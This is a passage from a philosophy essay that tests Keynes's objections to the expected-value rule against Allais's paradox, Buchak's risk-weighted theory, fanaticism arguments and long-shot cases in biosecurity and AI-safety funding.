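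This is a good reply for money, but Keynes's A is an amount of goodness, so it already takes account of how useful the money is. He asked whether a large but very improbable good is exactly as valuable as a smaller one that is proportionately more probable. *Risk*, a textbook chapter, argues for maximising expected utility on the simple ground that a rule should consider every outcome and weigh it in proportion to its probability. D'Alembert and Keynes doubted that the weight should be proportional to probability, so this argument would not have persuaded them.

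In section 11 of the chapter, Keynes suggested that a given good, like a given sum of money, might be worth less when it goes to someone who already has a great deal. This is one theory of the "organic" goodness that came up in his reply to Moore, and he thought it lay behind all principles of equality that do not rest on the diminishing utility of money. If it is true, he argued, a smaller but relatively certain good is better than a greater but proportionately more uncertain one. He cited d'Alembert, who wrote in his essay on smallpox inoculation that a community would gain on average if it could sacrifice a fifth of its citizens to ensure the health of the rest, but that no legislator could have the right to order this.

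Keynes's conclusion follows from his premise. Suppose the value of each person's good is its square root. Giving two people 5 units each then has a value of about 4.5, while tossing a coin to give them both 10 or both nothing has an average value of about 3.2. But this calculation still maximises an expectation. It changes the measure of goodness, as Bernoulli changed the measure of money, and Menger's objection applies in the same way unless goodness has an upper limit. D'Alembert's example does not help, because the sacrifice would be just as objectionable if everyone knew for certain that it would work.

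Showing that the rule itself is wrong requires reasonable choices that no measure of goodness can explain. The economist Maurice Allais offered some in 1953. In one version, many people prefer a sure £1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference means that 0.11 times the utility of £1 million is more than 0.10 times the utility of £5 million, and the second means that it is less. So no utility function can explain both preferences, however quickly the value of money diminishes.

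### Buchak's theory

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), defends people who choose in this way. In her theory, a gamble's value is the utility of its worst outcome plus each successive improvement in utility, weighted by a function of the probability p of doing at least that well. If the function is p itself, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use p² instead. If the utilities of nothing, £1 million and £5 million are 0, 1 and 2, p² gives both of Allais's preferences. The sure million is worth 1 and the gamble about 0.99, while the 10% chance of £5 million is worth 0.020 and the 11% chance of £1 million 0.012.

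If a bet pays A with probability p and nothing otherwise, squaring the probability gives a value of p²A. Since p² = p − pq, where q = 1 − p, this equals pA − pqA, which is the expectation E minus Keynes's risk R. So subtracting the whole of R is the same as using a power of the probability, which was one of d'Alembert's suggestions. Buchak's method also avoids the trouble with c, because it never values a bet that pays at least £101 at less than £101.

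It gives the uncapped St. Petersburg game a finite value. Paul is sure of one shilling. He has a 1/2 chance of at least one more, a 1/4 chance of at least another two after that, and so on. With the probabilities squared, the game is worth

1 + (1/4 × 1) + (1/16 × 2) + (1/64 × 4) + … = 1 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1.5 shillings

Such caution can be expensive. Someone who squares probabilities and judges each bet on its own would value an even chance of £100 at £25, and so would refuse to pay £30 for it. If they refuse 1,000 such bets on separate tosses of a fair coin, they give up an almost certain profit of around £20,000. Condorcet's appeal to the long run works for repeated bets on a fair coin, but it doesn't apply to someone who will play only once.

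Menger's objection is harder to answer. If the prizes quadruple instead of doubling, Paul receives 1, 4, 16 or 64 shillings and so on, and the successive increases are 3, 12 and 48. Multiplied by 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64, each adds 3/4 of a shilling, so the value is infinite again. With a more cautious function, the value would still be infinite if the prizes grew fast enough, unless the function reduced small probabilities to zero.

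Paul Weirich, whose 1984 solution also relies on aversion to risk, argued against this move that a bigger prize makes the gamble riskier, so no prize may be large enough to compensate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it implausible that a bigger prize increases the risk, and calls it pathological to refuse a $1 ticket with a one-in-ten chance however large the prize. Weirich is right about the risk by Keynes's measure, R = pqA, which is proportional to the prize. But the expectation increases in the same proportion, and so does the p²A that remains after subtracting the risk, so a large enough prize will still justify any finite stake.

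## Do Keynes's doubts defeat arguments from tiny chances of enormous value?

Some arguments about what to do rest on a very small chance of a very large good. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a donor with $2,000 to give. One charity would use the money to buy bednets and would certainly save one person from malaria. The other studies how to run computations on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, this research might one day make infinitely many happy lives possible. Even if the donation's chance of making the difference is 1 in 10^100, giving to the research has the greater expected value.

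Fanaticism is the thesis that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite good v, there is a finite good V so large that a chance ε of V, with nothing otherwise, is better than v for certain. If goodness has no upper limit, the rule of maximising expectation implies fanaticism, because the gamble has the higher expectation whenever V is greater than v/ε. Anyone who finds fanaticism absurd may hope that Keynes was right to doubt the rule.

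### The hope of heaven

Keynes considered one such argument. The *Port Royal Logic*, a seventeenth-century French textbook, and Bishop Butler had argued that we ought to sacrifice everything for the hope of heaven, even if we think it infinitely improbable. Keynes mentions an emperor who became a Roman Catholic without believing, as insurance against a disaster he could not disprove with certainty.

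Keynes's first reply was that an infinitesimal probability multiplied by an infinite good might be finite, or even infinitesimal. This works only against someone who says that the chance is infinitely small, because a finite chance, even 1 in 10^100, multiplied by an infinite good is still infinite. The reply also doesn't apply to long shots with finite prizes.

His second reply was that we cannot use the argument to choose between paths unless we have reason to think one is more likely than another to lead to the infinite good. This reply is better than his first, and resembles his reply to Moore about the far future. If a stranger promises us a vast reward for our wallet, we need some reason to think that handing it over makes the reward more likely than keeping it would. But when the prize is enormous, a very weak reason is enough. If one path raises the chance of saving 10^30 lives by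 1 in 10^20, it is better by ten billion lives in expectation. So the reply defeats arguments that rest on invented promises, but not those that rest on tiny chances supported by a little evidence.

### Testing the formulas on a long shot

Suppose one option saves one life for certain and another has a one-in-a-million chance of saving A lives. This example is not Keynes's. The table shows how large A must be for the second option to rank higher, using the expectation E, the conventional coefficient c, and the expectation minus the whole of Keynes's risk R.

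| Measure | Lives needed to beat one certain life |
|---|---|
| E = pA | 1 million |
| cA, with full weight (w = 1) | 2 million |
| cA, with w = 0.1 | 11 million |
| E − R = p²A | 1 trillion |

Each formula makes the long shot less attractive, but its value still grows in proportion to A, so none of them blocks fanaticism.

Subtracting more than R does block the argument, but it gives absurd results. A free ticket with a 5% chance of £1,000 has an E of £50 and an R of £47.50. If we subtract 1.1 times R, the ticket is worth −£2.25, even though its holder cannot lose anything. Raising the prize to £1 million lowers the ticket's value to −£2,250.

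An upper limit on the value of outcomes would also block fanaticism, but Keynes did not propose one. Wilkinson objects that such a limit has a strange consequence. If extra good counts for less as the world's total approaches the limit, then what we should do today may depend on how many happy lives there were in ancient Egypt.

### A thousand small steps

Someone who rejects the rule of expectation can still be led to fanaticism one step at a time. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange looks very good. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the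 person dies that night.

If each exchange cuts the probability by 1% and multiplies the prize by ten, about 1,375 exchanges reduce a certainty to one chance in a million, since 0.99^1375 is about 0.000001. If each option is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last must be better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory has one of three unattractive features: it is reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical; it is timid, so that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny loss of probability; or it gives up transitivity.

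The obvious objection to recklessness is that it seems crazy. Wilkinson answers that our intuitions about small chances are poor, and cites a study in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that we live only once, and too briefly for long shots to succeed. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, so even fanatical choices will eventually succeed if enough people make them.

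This is Condorcet's long-run argument with many people in place of many trials. Keynes's example of a coin with either two heads or two tails counts against it. Positronium research can succeed only if the universe has the right structure. If it does not, every donor who bets on the research loses, however many there are.

### Options with no ranking

Keynes's view that some choices between a greater good and a likelier one have no answer offers another way to resist the step-by-step argument. If two neighbouring options in the series have no ranking, the last option need not be better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas would still call this timid, because their definition requires only that the likelier prize be "no worse" than the larger ones. But it is a mild form of timidity, because it does not require anyone to say that a 1% loss of probability outweighs a prize of any size.

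However, Keynes's main reason for denying that options always have a ranking does not apply here, because every probability and every prize in the series is a number. He would have to rely on direct judgment, and he did not explain why it should fail to rank two options when all the numbers are known.

Tarsney (2026) supplies the missing argument in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*. Assuming exact probabilities throughout, Tarsney argues that both accepting fanaticism and denying it in general lead to irrational choices.

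The case against fanaticism uses games like the St. Petersburg game. A fanatic can construct a game that seems better than any prize it could pay. Suppose two such games depend on the same tosses of a blue coin, and the second always pays more than the first. Anyone who chooses the second may, after seeing the result, exchange the winnings for a new game with lower prizes, played with a green coin. The fanatic will make the exchange whatever the result, since the new game seems better than any fixed prize. Foreseeing this, the fanatic chooses the first blue game, although choosing the second and keeping the winnings would certainly have paid more. A fanatic could reply that every rule fails in infinite games, which Tarsney regards as the best defence.

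The case against refusing long shots in general starts from the fact that real choices are seldom between a certainty and a tiny chance. A voter, for example, slightly raises the probability of a result that may well happen anyway. Suppose we always prefer saving one life for certain to a one-in-a-million change in the probability of any outcome, however good. Imagine a million equally likely states of the world. We first save one more life in every state but give up a million lives in state 1. We then save another life in every state but give up a million in state 2, and so on through all the states. We prefer taking each step to not taking it, but after a million steps each state has gained a million lives and lost a million, so we are back where we began.

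Tarsney concludes that rational people may set an upper limit on utility or leave some long shots unranked against safer options. He also adds a restriction that Keynes lacked. Suppose a person ranks neither £100 nor £90 against a particular long shot. Choosing arbitrarily, they might exchange £100 for the long shot and then the long shot for £90. Tarsney holds that anyone who gives up the £100 must intend not to accept the £90 later.

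This is the most promising version of Keynes's reply, but it only removes the obligation to take long shots. Tarsney also allows a rational person to maximise expectation over as wide a range of finite prizes as they like.

### An example from biotechnology

Tarsney also works through a realistic case. In a 2023 study, forecasters with good records gave a median estimate of 1% for the chance of human extinction before 2100. He assumes that a tenth of this risk comes from biotechnology, and takes from another study the estimate that $250 billion spent on biosecurity would reduce that part by at least a hundredth. Each dollar then reduces the chance of extinction by

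(0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01) / 250 billion = 4 × 10⁻¹⁷

If the Earth can support ten billion lives a century for a billion years, human survival is worth 10^17 lives, and each dollar spent on biosecurity saves about four lives in expectation. One of the best public health programmes, which gives children vitamin A, saves a life for about $3,500, so biosecurity saves about 14,000 times as many lives per dollar in expectation.

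To apply Keynes's formulas, we assume that the vitamin programme is certain to work and that the evidence for it is complete. With an assumed weight of 0.1, the coefficient c reduces the four lives per dollar to about 0.36, which is still far more than the vitamin programme saves. The weight would have to fall below about 0.00007 to reverse the ranking. Keynes gave no method for telling a weight of 0.1 from one of 0.00007, so the coefficient cannot settle which option ranks higher.

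Subtracting the whole of R does reverse the ranking. A gift of $3,500 has a 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ chance of preventing extinction, so p²A is about two billionths of a life, compared with one life if the money is spent on vitamins. But the result depends on how we divide the spending, which makes the rule a poor guide. By the same measure, the $250 billion programme is worth ten million lives as a whole, but only about a seventh of a life in total if we value it as 71 million separate gifts of $3,500.

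### Are the stakes so high?

There are also more ordinary reasons to doubt the figure of 10^17 lives. If the risk of extinction stays at 1% a century for ever, humanity can expect to last about 100 more centuries, which amounts to 10^12 lives. By our calculation, biosecurity then saves one life per $25,000, so the vitamin programme is the better choice even under the unmodified rule of expectation.

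Keeping the larger figure requires believing that we live in what its proponents call a "time of perils". David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticises such arguments, explains what this involves in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). Existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, must be very high now. Within a few centuries it must fall to perhaps a ten-thousandth or a hundred-thousandth of its present level, and stay there for a million or a billion years.

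Tarsney replies that it would be overconfident to give this hypothesis a probability below about 0.1%. On the figures above, a 0.1% chance is enough for biosecurity to save a life for every $250. The vitamin programme does better only if the probability is below roughly one in 15,000.

Thorstad objects to assigning such probabilities without argument. Detailed claims about the distant future are easy to invent, and most must be extremely improbable because they exclude one another. He imagines a future in which a dictator named Carol tortures everyone for a very long time. Nobody should give this a 1% chance merely because the stakes would be high. Each further assumption that we accept at 1% also divides the expected benefit by 100. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad criticizes, replies in a comment that his 1% figure was illustrative and that the time of perils is far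 more credible than invented scenarios like Carol's.

They disagree about what the probability is, not about how to use it. Keynes's doctrine that some probabilities have no numerical value does apply here. He would probably have said that the evidence supports neither 1% nor one in a billion. If we can say only that the probability lies somewhere between those figures, the range includes the point at which the ranking reverses, so neither option is clearly better.

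### Priorities in AI

Arguments for working on AI safety involve both the chance that AI causes a catastrophe and the chance that a particular donor or worker prevents it, and these are easy to confuse.

Most people who work on the problem think the first probability is not tiny. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point and adds that we routinely guard against much smaller risks. Pilots train for engine failures, which cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, and nobody thinks this foolish. In the study that Tarsney uses, experts on extinction risks gave a median estimate of 6% for human extinction from any cause before 2100.

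The second probability is far smaller. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest 1 in 100,000 as a lower bound for the chance that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. If every dollar counts equally, a $3,500 gift has about a 1 in 29 billion chance of averting one.

Keynes's R measures the risk of a sacrifice made in vain, so it applies to the second probability. A donor who dislikes wasting money on things that make no difference has a reason to prefer vitamins. But someone who is cautious on behalf of the world should look at the probability that the world avoids catastrophe. Suppose this is 90% and we square it, as in Buchak's theory. Survival then counts for 0.81 of its full value, and a small increase in its probability counts for 1.8 times as much as it does in the expectation. So the formula that made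 the donor's gift nearly worthless now favours prevention, though it would do the opposite if catastrophe were more likely than not. If what matters is how well things go, and not whether we personally made the difference, this second calculation seems right.

The evidence behind these probabilities is thin. In a comment on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, one reader contrasts plane crashes, for which we have long records, with the chance that a year of AI safety research prevents a disaster. The reader would have to estimate that chance by multiplying perhaps five guesses, each uncertain by a factor of ten, so the answer could be uncertain by a factor of 100,000. Another comment suggests distrusting a probability because it lacks good support, not because it is small. This is close to Keynes's idea of weight. The essay's author would prefer to lower the estimate itself, which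 is the usual Bayesian answer.

Some critics conclude that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, which is a fair objection to a policy that depends on a precise figure. But low weight means that there is little evidence either way, so it undermines a confident claim that AI is safe as much as a confident claim that it is not. A government that does nothing is also relying on a judgment about the risk. Even if the probability has no number, it may be enough to know that a disaster is more likely than the accidents we already pay to prevent, a comparison that Keynes's theory allows.

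Unreliable evidence about the direction of an effect is more damaging to these arguments. Safety research might speed up the development of dangerous systems, or commit the field to early mistakes. If we cannot tell whether a project makes catastrophe more or less likely, Keynes's second reply to the *Port Royal Logic* applies, and the size of the stakes gives no reason to fund it.

Post-Keynesian economists, who built on Keynes's later work, would go further. G. L. S. Shackle held that probability does not apply to a "crucial experiment", a decision that nobody can repeat and that destroys the conditions in which it was made. Critics of effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, have extended this argument to existential risk. They recommend reversible actions, institutions that limit the damage from mistakes, and policies that work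 tolerably well in many possible futures. This is sensible advice, and since extinction is irreversible, it seems to support some spending on prevention, but it does not determine how much. Keynes also did not share Shackle's premise, because his logical probabilities never depended on repeated trials.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

The small chance that one donor makes a difference may matter less than it seems. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) and his later book replace the rule of expectation with a weaker principle, stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach some level.

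Taken alone, a long shot does not dominate a certain good, because it is less likely to achieve anything at all. But we are also very uncertain about how much good there is in parts of the world that we cannot affect, such as the lives of past people and animals. If this uncertainty spreads over billions of lives' worth of value, saving one life raises the chance that the world's total reaches any given level by less than about one in a billion. A long shot with a greater chance of a vast gain can do more for the chance of reaching every level. Tarsney finds that, if extreme totals are not too improbable, the long shot dominates when its probability exceeds roughly the certain gain divided by the spread of the uncertainty. (He measures the spread by the range that contains the middle half of the possibilities.)

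By Greaves and MacAskill's figure, a $3,500 gift to AI safety would pass this test when compared with saving one life if the spread were more than about 29 billion lives. Uncertainty about human lives alone might not make the spread that large, but Tarsney thinks uncertainty about animals makes it much larger. His estimates for extinction risk in general fall on both sides of the threshold, and he thinks prevention probably passes.

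This is a serious challenge to Keynes's objection about risk because it does not assume that a good's value is proportional to its probability. It does assume that goodness adds up across the whole world and that the probabilities have numerical values, which Keynes denied in most cases. It also has a limit, which Tarsney illustrates with someone who wears full protective equipment to work every day in case they are unknowingly carrying a new disease that could end humanity. If the future at stake is large enough, the rule of expectation might require this precaution, but the probability is so small that stochastic dominance probably does not.
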